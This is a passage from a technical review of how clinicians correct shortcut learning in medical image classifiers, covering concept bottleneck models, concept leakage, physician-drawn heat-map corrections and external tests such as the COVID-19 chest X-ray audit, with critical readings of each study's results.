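They tested it on ovarian ultrasound from the Mayo Clinic, with 361 training samples, 164 test samples and 644 more from a different distribution. The 34 concepts came from clinical records and included ascites (fluid in the abdomen) and papillary projections, and clinicians helped make the final selection. The second dataset, CheXpert 5×200, has 1,000 chest X-rays covering five findings. Software extracted its ten concepts from the written reports by matching phrases and checking for negations.

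| Test | Original | Concepts added | Head fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian, 164 samples, accuracy | 89.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Ovarian, 644 samples, accuracy | 73.0% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| Chest X-rays, accuracy | 53.7% | 57.0% | 59.0% |
| Chest X-rays, AUC | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

(For the chest X-rays, "original" means a linear classifier fitted to the existing network's features.)

These gains are small. On the larger ovarian set, fine-tuning corrected about eight more cases out of 644, and the paper gives no margins of error. On the smaller set, adding the concept layer reduced the number of correct diagnoses by about seven out of 164, and fine-tuning recovered none of them. Among the chest findings, the AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.90 for collapsed lung tissue but fell from 0.83 to 0.80 for oedema. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the held-out cases used for the edits were separate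 from the test cases. If they overlapped, even these small gains are overstated.

A more basic gap is that step 5 skips every case the head already classifies correctly, so a melanoma classified correctly because of a ruler in the image would never come up for correction. The search also accepts any concept values that produce the right diagnosis, even if they are not true of the patient. Clinical experts reviewed the ovarian edits, but Thapa and colleagues don't report how often the experts agreed with the edits.

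It is also doubtful that the fine-tuning in step 6 penalises reliance on artefacts, which is what Thapa and colleagues expect it to do. Suppose text on the scan pushes the head towards "malignant", and the head misclassifies a benign mass whose scan contains text. The search sets the text score to 0, which changes the prediction to "benign", and the software stores that edited case. But in a linear head, an input of 0 contributes nothing to the update of its weight, so the edited case cannot reduce the weight on text. The original case, with the text score left at 1 and the label "benign", would have reduced it. A developer could also set that weight to zero directly, as Wang and colleagues did with the asthma term.

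Thapa and colleagues stress a limitation of taking concepts from radiologists' notes, which describe a whole study with many views and don't link phrases to particular frames. If the notes mention ascites, every image in the study may get that label, including frames where no fluid is visible, and the model then has to predict "ascites" from something else in the picture. BioMedCLIP doesn't solve this, since it learned from published literature rather than hospital records. Thapa and colleagues plan to work on methods that match phrases in the notes to the right images.

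### Concept leakage

Everything above assumes that a score labelled "narrowing" contains information about narrowing and nothing else. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested this on the same knee data by training models with only one concept each. A single finding gives limited information about the grade, so such a model should do badly if its score reflects only that finding. When they predicted the grade from the radiologists' true value of one concept, the error was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models, which predicted the grade from the X-ray through one estimated concept, had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 for joint training with all ten concepts.

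The extra accuracy had to come from information in the score that is unrelated to the concept it is named after, which is called concept leakage. This can happen because a radiologist's score is one of a few whole numbers, while the model's estimate can be any number. Estimates of 1.1 and 1.4 both read as "mild narrowing", but $f$ can learn that 1.4 means mild narrowing in a knee that otherwise looks bad. A radiologist who replaces 1.4 with 1 thinks she is only correcting the narrowing score, but she also removes information about the rest of the knee.

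In an extreme case, replacing a model's concept estimates with the true values makes its predictions worse. Koh and colleagues had already seen this slightly raise the error in a joint model with $\lambda$ at 0.01. At $\lambda=1$, which Margeloiu and colleagues also used, corrections still helped when the model had all ten concepts. Corrections can therefore still help despite leakage, but a clinician can't tell from the display how much of her correction will affect the prediction as intended. The independent models showed little sign of leakage, with one-concept errors of 0.58 to 0.79.

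*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts record, so the model may learn to encode information about spread in the tumour-grade score. If an oncologist then corrects the grade, the recommendation changes for reasons unrelated to the grade.

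They measure leakage for concept $i$ as

$$\text{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i,y)-I(c_i,y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

where $I$ is mutual information (how much knowing one quantity tells about another) and $H(y)$ is the uncertainty in the diagnosis. The score is above zero when the model's estimate reveals more about the diagnosis than the true concept does. Ordinary accuracy figures can miss the problem entirely. On an artificial dataset, two of their models each had over 99% accuracy on both the concepts and the task. After every concept had been set to its true value, one model lost nothing and the other fell 30 percentage points below what the true concepts allow. Across models trained on skin lesions, the leakage score correlated only moderately (0.49) with the accuracy lost in this way, so it is a warning sign more than a precise test.

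Leakage also undermines the suggested fix for text on ultrasound scans. Setting the weight on the "text" concept to zero has little effect if the scores for other concepts contain the same information.

A concept prediction can also rely on a shortcut, because $g$ is still an ordinary network. In heat maps that Margeloiu and colleagues computed for bird photographs, the score for "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, though they concede that the heat-map methods may be at fault. Koh and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they gave each bird species a typical background in training and switched the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got 63% of the birds wrong, and the joint concept model got 48% wrong. Many species share a concept such as "black wing", so no single background predicts it. A hospital's film marker might still predict a clinical concept, and Koh and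 colleagues warn that the benefit depends on the concepts and the shift.

### Remedies and their price

The surest way to prevent leakage is to pass only yes-or-no values to $f$ and train the two functions independently, so that the values have no spare precision to carry extra information. Parisini and colleagues found practically no leakage in such "hard" models, but the models are less accurate. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that they start far below the alternatives and improve slowly when a user corrects only a few concepts, as a busy clinician would. That paper instead penalises surplus information in the concept scores during training, and its models improved steadily with each corrected group of concepts. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a penalty on leakage itself, which cut measured leakage from 0.208 to 0.145 and roughly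 halved the error in the concepts. Its example concept is "athletic performance", so the penalty's effect on models for radiographs remains unknown.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage should be allowed. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, he argues, so a model that uses only those concepts will be inaccurate. He proposes letting the model carry extra information in a separate channel and training it to predict well after someone has set every concept to its true value. On bird photographs with only 22 concepts, such a model reached 73% accuracy, against 48% for a model with almost no leakage, and it still improved when he corrected its concepts. This is a good argument for the biopsy model, which would otherwise ignore metastases. But the list of reasons shown to the oncologist would still omit the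 decisive one.

Clinicians will also rarely check every concept. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for harmless leakage and still perform much worse when someone corrects its concepts. They found that his training method reduces the harm once all concepts are correct but does not reliably prevent it when only some are, as in the bone-spur example. They therefore penalise the model during training whenever correcting one more concept raises its loss. They report that combining this penalty with his method made harmful partial corrections much rarer and milder without reducing accuracy.

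Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, show why such results need a second look. Averaged over many corrections,

loss after correction = loss before correction + harm − gain

where harm is the average increase in loss (counting zero where a correction helped) and gain is the average decrease, counted the same way. A model that ignored its users completely would have zero harm. On breast ultrasound from three sources, they compared training for the average correction with training for the worst one. Worst-case training reduced the harm but reduced the gain by more in all 21 comparisons, so the corrected predictions were worse. They also repeated the penalty of Verghese and colleagues on birds. It lowered the harm for all 80 sets of concepts, and for all 80 it raised the overall loss, almost entirely because the predictions were worse before anyone corrected anything.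 A hospital that is offered a model with "safe" corrections should therefore ask how good its predictions are before and after them, as well as how rarely they backfire.

### Who labels the concepts?

Concept models need experts to label findings as well as diagnoses. For one of the breast ultrasound collections, Lai and colleagues had a radiologist and a sonographer each describe every image in six fields, such as the margin and orientation of the lesion. The two had eight and nine years' experience of such scans, and a third reader with 16 years' experience settled their disagreements. The trained models still predicted the concepts poorly. Concept labels can partly offset the work of labelling by reducing the amount of training data needed. A sequential model trained on about a quarter of the knee data matched an ordinary network trained on all of it. Koh and colleagues add that labelling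 extra findings may take little additional effort when a doctor has to look at the image anyway.

Vision-language models could supply concepts without this work, but the evidence so far doesn't support relying on them. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that models with automatically generated concepts still tend to perform worse than ordinary networks, and that the approach needs a vision-language model competent in the specialty. Thapa and colleagues tested one on the chest X-rays without further training, and it named the correct finding 33.9% of the time, whereas guessing among five equally common findings would be right about 20% of the time. They took their own concepts from clinical records and reports, and they don't report how accurate the concept scores are, which a clinician would need to know before correcting one.

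*Weakly Supervised Concept Learning with Class-Level Priors for Interpretable Medical Diagnosis* (2025) describes a method that needs neither concept labels for each image nor a vision-language model. Experts or existing statistics supply only the general relation between each concept and each diagnosis. This is far less work, but two knees with the same grade can have different findings, so a concept score learned from what is typical of a diagnosis may reflect the diagnosis instead of whether the concept is present in the image.

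## Physicians who redraw a model's heat maps

A physician can correct a concept score only if someone named and labelled that concept before training, but she can correct a heat map without such labels by drawing on the image. If the disease is in the lung but the heat map marks the shoulder, she can outline the diseased part of the lung, and software can train the model until its heat map fits the outline. *MEDebiaser* (Shi, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets physicians do this without writing code.

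MEDebiaser began with interviews of five physicians and four engineers, who had all worked on joint projects involving medical models. One surgeon said she had no way to fix the errors she spotted in a model. One engineer said physicians often didn't want to spend much time annotating images. MEDebiaser therefore trains a model first and has physicians draw outlines afterwards, mainly on images that the model seems to misread.

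The system particularly targets models' tendency to neglect rare findings and to confuse findings that often occur together. This confusion resembles a shortcut, since a model may predict one finding from signs of another.

### From heat map to polygon to new model

A round of correction has five steps:

1. The model trains on labelled images. It gives a separate yes-or-no prediction for each finding, because one image can show several.
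2. The software computes a Grad-CAM heat map for each finding on images held back from training.
3. It sorts these images for review.
4. The physician either accepts a heat map, which the software saves as an outline, or draws a polygon around the region that the model should have used.
5. The software trains the model further on the outlines, then displays the new heat maps and the number of correct predictions on the test images.

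Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer of the network, which holds a grid of $h\times w$ cells for each feature it has learned. If $A^c_{ij}$ is the activity of feature $c$ in one cell and $s$ is the model's score for a finding, the heat map $H$ is

$$\alpha_c=\frac{1}{hw}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^c_{ij}},\qquad H=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c\alpha_c A^c\Big)$$

The weight $\alpha_c$ is the average response of the score to feature $c$. The map is the sum of the features multiplied by these weights, with negative values set to zero by the ReLU function, so it does not show evidence against the finding. The map is also coarse, because DenseNet, the network Shi and colleagues used, reduces an image 224 pixels wide to a grid of 7 by 7 cells. The physician sees those 49 values enlarged into a smooth overlay.

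To use the polygon, the software adds a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=w_p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}}+w_a\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(H_i-M_i)^2$$

Here $M_i$ is 1 if pixel $i$ lies inside the polygon and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is the number of pixels. The software balances the weights $w_p$ and $w_a$ according to how common the finding is.

Ross and colleagues only penalized the use of regions that a person had ruled out. This penalty also requires the heat map to fill the polygon, so it can penalize an accurate map more than a blurred one. Suppose an image has four cells, the polygon covers the first two, and the lesion lies entirely in the first. A heat map of (1, 0, 0, 0) marks the lesion exactly and has an error of 0.25. A blurred map of (0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5) has a lower error, 0.205, although almost half its heat is outside the polygon. A physician who draws generously around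 a small lesion may therefore teach the model to produce a blurrier map.

The sort order in step 3 determines which faults she sees. She can sort images by how far the prediction is from the correct answer, by how spread out the heat map is, or by how strongly the finding depends on other findings. A correct, confident prediction that rests on a film marker is unlikely to come up under the first two orders, because its error is small and its heat map is compact.

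The third order has a different problem. Its published formula, read literally, can give a score near 0 to a finding that often accompanies others, although scores near 1 are supposed to indicate a high risk of confusion. For each finding, the formula adds up $1/(M_{cj}+0.01)$ over the other findings $j$ that often accompany it, where $M_{cj}$ is the number of shared images, and divides by the same sum over all other findings. A finding that never accompanies it adds 100 to the denominator, while one that accompanies it 41 times adds only 0.02. In the ear images described below, foreign bodies occur with outer ear infection in 41 images and with impacted earwax in 26, but never with three of the other findings, so their score is at most 0.0006.

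### One hundred X-rays with outlines

Shi and colleagues tested the loss on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Software extracted the labels, which cover 14 findings, from the radiology reports. The researchers used about a tenth of the images, 80% of them for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

Physicians then chose 100 images, focusing on pleural thickening, a thickening of the lining around the lungs. It is fairly rare in the collection, and the model often got it wrong. The physicians outlined the regions for all the relevant findings in each image. For comparison, the team also tried 50 images chosen the same way, and 50 or 100 picked at random.

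| Further training | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.613 | 0.129 | 0.306 |
| 100 chosen images, prediction loss only | 0.613 | 0.140 | 0.320 |
| 50 random images, both losses | 0.610 | 0.131 | 0.295 |
| 100 random images, both losses | 0.631 | 0.141 | 0.323 |
| 50 chosen images, both losses | 0.620 | 0.138 | 0.312 |
| 100 chosen images, both losses | 0.675 | 0.160 | 0.375 |

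Precision is the share of flagged images that have the finding, and recall is the share of images with the finding that the model flags.

The most useful comparison is between the two models trained on the same 100 chosen images. Extra training without the outlines left the AUC at 0.613, so the rise to 0.675 apparently came from the attention loss. But the experiment did not test meaningless outlines. Friedrich and colleagues found that one penalty helped as much with masks in irrelevant places as with correct ones, so what the physicians drew may matter less than it appears from the table.

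The paper doesn't make clear which findings its figures cover. It discusses precision and recall under pleural thickening but describes the AUC as overall performance, and its tables name no finding. The recall values are hard to reconcile with a single run on one finding. Two different recalls measured on the same $n$ positive images must differ by at least $1/n$, so values of 0.320 and 0.323 require at least 250 positives. The test set had about 1,100 images, and even the most common finding in the collection would appear in about 200 of them. The figures may therefore be averages over several findings.

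Shi and colleagues report no repeated runs or margins of error, so some of the improvement could be due to chance. The physicians also selected the 100 images after reviewing images from both the validation and the test set. If any of the 100 came from the test set, the model was trained on images later used to score it. That would inflate the scores of every model in the table that had further training.

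Even the best figures fall far short of what clinical use would require. If these figures do describe pleural thickening, 84 of every 100 flagged X-rays would be false alarms, and the model would still miss five of every eight patients who had it. An AUC of 0.675 is closer to guessing (0.5) than to a perfect ranking (1). The experiment offers some evidence that outlines can improve a weak model, but no evidence that they can make a good model safer.

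### Six ear specialists and six engineers

In the second study, Shi and colleagues tested whether physicians could use the system. They randomly paired six ear, nose and throat specialists with six machine-learning engineers. The dataset contained 3,084 endoscope images of the ear, covering seven possible findings. After a ten-minute tutorial, each pair worked on one finding, a foreign body in the ear canal. Only the physicians operated the system, and partners could talk only while evaluating a new version of the model.

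This rule reflects the division of work the system is meant to support. The physician decides whether the model relied on the right part of the image, and the engineer checks the performance figures, since a model can have sensible heat maps and still be overfitted to a few corrected images. In the earlier interviews, an engineer described a project in which a model learned something false because physicians used it improperly, and one physician said he preferred to double-check performance with engineers.

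All six physicians finished in the time allowed:

| Physician | Rounds | Labels corrected | Annotation time | Seconds per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 49 | 1,026 s | 21 |
| 2 | 4 | 25 | 518 s | 21 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 419 s | 23 |
| 4 | 3 | 18 | 388 s | 22 |
| 5 | 5 | 49 | 1,127 s | 23 |
| 6 | 4 | 23 | 474 s | 21 |

The times exclude training, which runs between rounds. Physicians 4 and 5 needed almost the same time per label, and the gap between their times arose because physician 5 corrected far more labels. Shi and colleagues instead attribute the gap to drawing style, because physician 4 drew rough outlines and physician 5 placed many careful points.

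Physicians 3 and 4 saved time by accepting the heat maps of correct predictions and redrawing only those of wrong predictions. Physician 2 also concentrated on wrong predictions, because the explanations for correct ones usually made sense to him. However, this approach gives the least attention to correct predictions made for the wrong reasons.

On a seven-point scale, the physicians rated the system's handling of rare findings 5.67, and the engineers rated it 4.83. For telling apart findings that occur together, the scores were 5.17 and 4.5. Several physicians had noticed the heat maps moving towards the right regions, in one case onto a strand of hair in the ear canal. Two engineers said the performance figures had changed only slightly, which they blamed on the small number of annotations. The paper gives no accuracy figures for this study, so the physicians' more favourable view is based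 mostly on the heat maps.

The physicians agreed that correcting selected images was less work than annotating a whole dataset, with a mean score of 5.67 for time saved, but none of them had to annotate a whole dataset in the study. Physician 2 still did not want to spend much time on corrections, and physician 5 warned that the work would be exhausting with a lot of data. Shi and colleagues therefore describe the tool as suited to dedicated sessions outside patient care, and they want engineers to test every new version on held-back data before anyone else uses it.

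### A shortcut inside the permitted region

*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Pfeuffer, Baum and colleagues, 2023) describes a project at Frankfurt's university hospital that involved physicians in developing a model to distinguish between normal chest X-rays, COVID-19 and other viral pneumonia. In each cycle of the work, the team trained a model, inspected its explanations together, discussed what was wrong with the model or the data, and then decided whether to continue, stop, or prepare the model for use.

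The first model, trained on a popular public dataset, classified 91.06% of test images correctly. Its heat maps showed that it relied heavily on the letter R to recognise COVID-19. Radiographers place this letter on the film to mark the patient's right side, but not every X-ray in the dataset had it. Pfeuffer and colleagues suspect that hospitals hit hard by the pandemic used equipment that adds the letter automatically, or that the letter was easier to place for patients lying face down.

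They made an instruction video and hired crowdworkers to mark the torso, lungs and throat on nearly 3,000 X-rays, rather than asking physicians to redraw the heat maps. The physicians had advised them on which regions to include. They then retrained the model, using Ross and colleagues' penalty on everything outside the marked regions, and accuracy rose to 94.50%.

The team found Grad-CAM too coarse for medical detail and switched to VarGrad, which gives finer maps. Four physicians, three computer scientists and three information-systems researchers reviewed the new maps in a joint video session. Only the physicians wondered why the model was marking areas around the shoulders. They recognised these areas as growing bone, which differs between children and adults.

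The team then checked where the images came from. All the normal and viral pneumonia X-rays came from children, while most of the COVID-19 patients were adults. The model could get many answers right by telling a child from an adult. Several published models had used the same dataset without anyone noticing the problem.

No outline could have fixed this, so the dataset had to change. The torso was a permitted region, which may be why the penalty did not stop the model from using the shoulders. A tighter mask around the lungs would have excluded the shoulders, but the ribs and chest size would still have revealed the patient's age.

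In the next cycle, the team trained one model only on the children's X-rays, to separate normal lungs from viral pneumonia. It reached 93.91% accuracy, although images of the same patient may have been in both the training and test data. For another model, the team used normal and pneumonia images from ChestX-ray14, leaving out poor-quality ones. Accuracy on three classes fell to 67.23%. This model often mistook COVID-19 for other pneumonia on images from a hospital in Hannover, and the team stopped to rethink the project.

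The fall suggests that much of the earlier accuracy depended on the mismatched data. It does not measure the effect of the penalty, because the last model was trained without the crowdworkers' masks. That model may also have had new shortcuts available, since its COVID-19 images still came from a different collection than those of the other two classes.

Pfeuffer and colleagues also hoped that physicians would learn from the explanations. The maps for COVID-19 often showed clouds of dots in the lungs, which the researchers thought might indicate changes in blood vessels. The maps are weak evidence for this hypothesis because the models could have used obvious non-medical cues in the images instead.

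The project never produced a usable model, but its physicians found a shortcut that nobody had named in advance, which most participants in the studies of unfamiliar shortcuts failed to do. The Frankfurt physicians had a joint session to look for shortcuts, no patient to diagnose, and colleagues who could check where the images came from. A MEDebiaser user who noticed the shoulders could write a note about them, but she could correct the model only by outlining the lungs again.

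### Cheaper marks

Drawing outlines takes up physicians' time. In a usability test by Shi and colleagues, a polygon took 19.7 seconds on average and a rectangular box 12.4 seconds, but polygons were more accurate (0.92 against 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1). At that speed, drawing one polygon per image would take about 33 minutes for 100 X-rays and about 49 hours for the roughly 9,000 training images in their X-ray experiment.

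Rao, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *IMIL*, tried a quicker way to mark images. They trained a network to detect tuberculosis on 530 chest X-rays and paused after 70 of 100 passes through the data. The software then selected the 20 training images on which the network was most confidently wrong. For each one, a radiology resident saw the X-ray, the heat map, the prediction and the correct label, and chose the relevant squares on a 4-by-4 grid. The software blacked out the other squares and replaced the original image with this version for the remaining 30 passes.

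Three residents each corrected a separate model in less than 30 minutes. Rao and colleagues report a 4.2% improvement in accuracy over the uncorrected network. The test set had 132 images, so if the 4.2% means percentage points, the improvement amounts to five or six more correct answers.

The comparison models used standard ways of altering training images, including one that removes random patches. But none was trained on the same 20 images with random regions blacked out, so the study can't separate the effect of the residents' knowledge from that of changing the hardest images late in training. Blacking out regions also discards real signs of disease, because the residents had instructions to favour a single region even if several were relevant. And if most of the 20 images had the same label, the model could learn to predict that label from the black squares.

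Slany, Ott and colleagues (2022), in *CAIPI in Practice*, provide the clearest negative result. They built a simple interface for CAIPI, Teso and Kersting's counterexample method. When the model makes a correct prediction for the wrong reason, the user marks the correct region. The software then cuts out that region and resizes, rotates and moves it to make new images with the same label.

They tested it on a small network that had to tell chest CT scans from abdominal ones. The network started with 100 labelled images and received another 100, one at a time, chosen because its predictions for them were the least certain. Its highest accuracy was 96.0% with no extra images per correction, and 95.4%, 94.5% and 96.8% with one, three and five. The overlap between its explanations and the correct regions stayed between 40% and 45%, and neither measure showed a trend. Asking for the correct region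 after wrong predictions as well made no clear difference.

The same network trained on 14,000 labelled images reached 94.7%. The loop therefore needed far fewer labels, but this reduction came from choosing which images to label. The reduction is also somewhat overstated, because Slany and colleagues report the highest test accuracy reached at any point in the loop.

Their explanation for the failure is convincing. Teso and Kersting had planted a misleading square in their images, so the corrections had a definite fault to remove. The CT scans had no planted square, and the network was already close to its limit on an easy task. Corrections can't improve accuracy much if the model has no important fault. The resized and shifted cut-outs also looked unlike the test images, in which the body is near the centre.

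| Study | Who marked the images | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, X-rays | Physicians | Polygons on 100 images | AUC from 0.613 to 0.675 |
| Shi and colleagues, ears | Six ear specialists | 18 to 49 labels each, 6 to 19 minutes | Slight changes, according to two engineers |
| Pfeuffer and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Three regions on nearly 3,000 images | Accuracy from 91.1% to 94.5%, with an age shortcut remaining |
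| Rao and colleagues | Three radiology residents | Grid squares on 20 images each, under 30 minutes | Accuracy up 4.2% on 132 images |
| Slany and colleagues | Users of a simple interface | Corrections during 100 rounds | No clear benefit from correcting explanations |

The studies used different tasks and models, so the table can't show which kind of mark is most worth the effort, but a rough mark may often be enough. When a heat map has only 49 cells, a carefully drawn polygon has more detail than the map can reproduce, and a 16-square grid loses less than one might expect. Crowdworkers can also mark the lungs well enough to exclude a film marker. But they could not have recognised growing bone, so a project with little physician time should probably use it for inspecting explanations.

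### How a heat map can improve while the reason stays the same

The ear specialists took the heat maps' movement onto the foreign bodies as a sign of progress, but the loss rewards that movement. In Friedrich and colleagues' tests on skin images, part of the improvement from such a penalty appeared only in the Grad-CAM maps.

The network's structure shows one way this can happen. A DenseNet averages each feature over all the cells and computes its scores from the averages. Suppose one feature detects a film marker and has a weight of 4 in the pneumonia score. On a grid of four cells, it is active only in the corner with the marker, so its values are (0, 0, 0, 1). Its average is 0.25, so it adds 4 × 0.25 = 1 to the score.

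Suppose that further training moves this activity to a cell over the lung, giving (1, 0, 0, 0). The feature still detects the marker and adds 1 to the score, but the heat map now marks the lung. The network can do this because each cell in a late layer receives information from a large part of the image. The prediction loss is unchanged and the attention loss is lower, so training could favour this solution. There is no evidence that MEDebiaser's models did this, but their heat maps could not show it. To find out, someone would have to erase the marker and see whether the prediction changed.

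A heat map can also mark the right place when the model uses the wrong feature there. If a tube crosses the diseased part of a lung, a physician's polygon will contain both the tube and the diseased tissue.

Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, studied how heat maps relate to accuracy on a larger scale. They used a public collection of chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around abnormalities, and trained separate models for seven findings. For each finding, they compared ordinary training with seven versions of an explanation loss at four settings of its weight, training 224 models in total. The loss was the share of the hottest part of the heat map that lay outside the boxes. Unlike the loss in MEDebiaser, it does not require the map to fill a box, because a box may contain a lot of healthy tissue.

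As the weight of the explanation loss increased, median accuracy hardly changed, but mean accuracy fell slightly and results varied more. Stronger supervision therefore made some models less accurate. In Faruqui and Dubey's detailed example, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), the heat map shrank from a diffuse cloud to a compact area near the boxes, and peak accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

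Whether the maps improved overall depends on the measure. As the weight rose, a larger share of all the heat fell inside the boxes. But the share of the hottest pixels inside them decreased, and so did the share of boxes that were at least 1% hot. Ordinary models did fairly well on that last measure because the threshold was low and their maps spread over most of the image.

The share of the hottest pixels inside the boxes fell, which is strange because the loss was supposed to increase it. A possible reason is that the formula first converts the heat map into a yes-or-no mask of the hottest half. A small change in the model usually leaves this mask unchanged, so the formula as written gives training almost no gradient. The mask also limits the score. If it always contains at least half the image, boxes covering a tenth of the image can hold at most a fifth of the hot pixels.

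Faruqui and Dubey call the match between map and boxes "spatial faithfulness". This differs from faithfulness as defined earlier, because a box records where a radiologist saw disease, not what the model used. Faruqui and Dubey also cite benchmark studies that found many heat-map methods inconsistent and warned against validating them by eye alone.

The models' accuracy may have stayed stable because they replaced evidence outside the boxes with equally useful evidence inside them, which would be a real improvement. Or they may have kept using the same evidence while their heat maps changed. Testing on images from the same collection can't show which happened.

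## Chest X-ray tests of whether a correction worked

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used images from other hospitals to audit classifiers that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Their audit shows what a test of a corrected model has to include, although they did not correct any models.

### The COVID-19 audit

Several teams had reported highly accurate COVID-19 classifiers. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way on the same kind of data. The positive images, 408 X-rays from 262 patients, came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources. The negative images came from ChestX-ray14, a collection of X-rays from a single US hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The outside test used two collections from the Valencia region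 of Spain, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images.

The networks did well on new images from the original sources but lost half their predictive performance on the Spanish ones. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly outside their own collections, although those images came from one region and one research team.

DeGrave and colleagues checked several less worrying explanations for the gap. Simpler models lost just as much performance. Some infected patients in Spain might have had normal-looking lungs, but the gap remained when the researchers counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

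The researchers then looked for the shortcuts with heat maps, which often highlighted the letters that show the patient's left or right side, as well as arrows, image edges and the diaphragm. They also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The network changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but also added or removed side markers and altered the image borders.

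The researchers confirmed the suspicion by editing images by hand. When they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the image that received the marker typical of positive images and fell for the other. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds.

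Some shortcuts work at more than one hospital. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both sets of images, and both sets also showed a difference in patient positioning. If COVID-19 patients in both places were more often men, a network could use sex as a clue and keep some of its accuracy abroad. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance. Their conclusion follows if shortcuts explain all of the lost half and at least a little of the rest, though they did not measure how much of the rest shortcuts explain.

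### What a test of a corrected model needs

An example shows why external validation isn't enough. Pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain. Suppose a model diagnoses it only by detecting drains. At the training hospital, 75 of 100 patients with pneumothorax have a drain, and so do 25 of 100 patients without it. The model correctly classifies 150 of the 200 patients, or 75%.

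The model also scores 75% at a second hospital with the same treatment habits. Accuracy falls to 50% if testers choose patients so that half of each group has a drain, and to 25% if they reverse the original proportions. The model also misses the pneumothorax in every untreated patient, and these patients need the diagnosis most.

A test of a corrected model therefore needs four parts:

1. External validation. The COVID-19 networks looked accurate until DeGrave and colleagues tried them on images from elsewhere.
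2. Images in which the shortcut no longer tracks the disease. Testers can select cases so that the link disappears or reverses, or they can edit the shortcut itself and compare the effect with that of random edits.
3. Results by subgroup. At a minimum, these should separate patients with and without the shortcut, among both the sick and the healthy.
4. A check for new shortcuts. A network that stops using one may start using another, as the bird classifier did when it switched from branches to a chain.

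*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to check image collections for possible shortcuts. A "detective" is a classifier that responds to one image property, such as sharpness or contrast. If it can tell the COVID-19 images in a collection from the others, that property is a possible shortcut. Sharpness and contrast both separated the classes in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. The method can rule out only properties for which someone has built a detective.

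Testers should run the uncorrected model on the same images so they can tell what the correction changed. MEDebiaser's X-ray experiment took its test images from the same collection as the training images and included none of the four parts. In the United States, a manufacturer could set minimum scores for each part as acceptance criteria in a predetermined change control plan, which lists model changes that the Food and Drug Administration authorises in advance.

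### Better generalisation without better heat maps

Many corrections are based on the assumption that a model will work better at other hospitals once it relies on the right part of the image. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, started from this assumption and tested it. They used masks that mark the relevant part of each training image and compared four ways to make a network ignore everything else.

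Two of the methods, Ross and colleagues' penalty and GradMask, penalise the network's sensitivity to pixels outside the mask. GradMask penalises the effect of those pixels on the gap between the two class scores.

The other two work on the network's internal summary of the image. For each training image $x$, the software makes a copy, $x_{\text{masked}}$, in which it shuffles the pixels outside the mask. The copy keeps their brightness values but loses any shapes, such as letters. The simplest method, ActDiff, adds a penalty whenever the network summarises the two versions differently:

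$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}}+\lambda\,\lVert o(x_{\text{masked}})-o(x)\rVert_2$$

Here $o$ is the output of a late layer. The fourth method trains a second network to tell the two kinds of summary apart, while the first network learns to prevent this. As a control, Viviano and colleagues also trained a network on only the shuffled copies.

The first test used artificial images with one or two crosses. The network had to tell how many there were, but in the 500 training images, the position of a small box in one of the bottom corners also revealed the answer. In the validation and test images, the box was in the opposite corner. An uncorrected network relied on the box and reached an AUC of about 0, meaning it ranked nearly every pair of images in the wrong order. All four methods stopped the network from relying on the box, although the two sensitivity penalties trained erratically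 and never reached the best scores. Networks with better heat maps generally had better AUCs. The control was an exception. It also learned to count crosses, but its heat maps still marked the box.

For the medical tests, Viviano and colleagues chose images from public X-ray collections so that the disease was correlated with the hospital in one task and with the direction of the X-ray in the other. They then changed this correlation in the test images. Training with masks again improved performance on the changed images, but this time a network's performance was not strongly related to how well its heat maps matched the masks.

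A hospital therefore can't accept or reject a corrected model based on how its heat maps look. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be in a particular part of the image. The sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, for example, affect the lungs as much as the background, so a mask around the lungs can't remove them.

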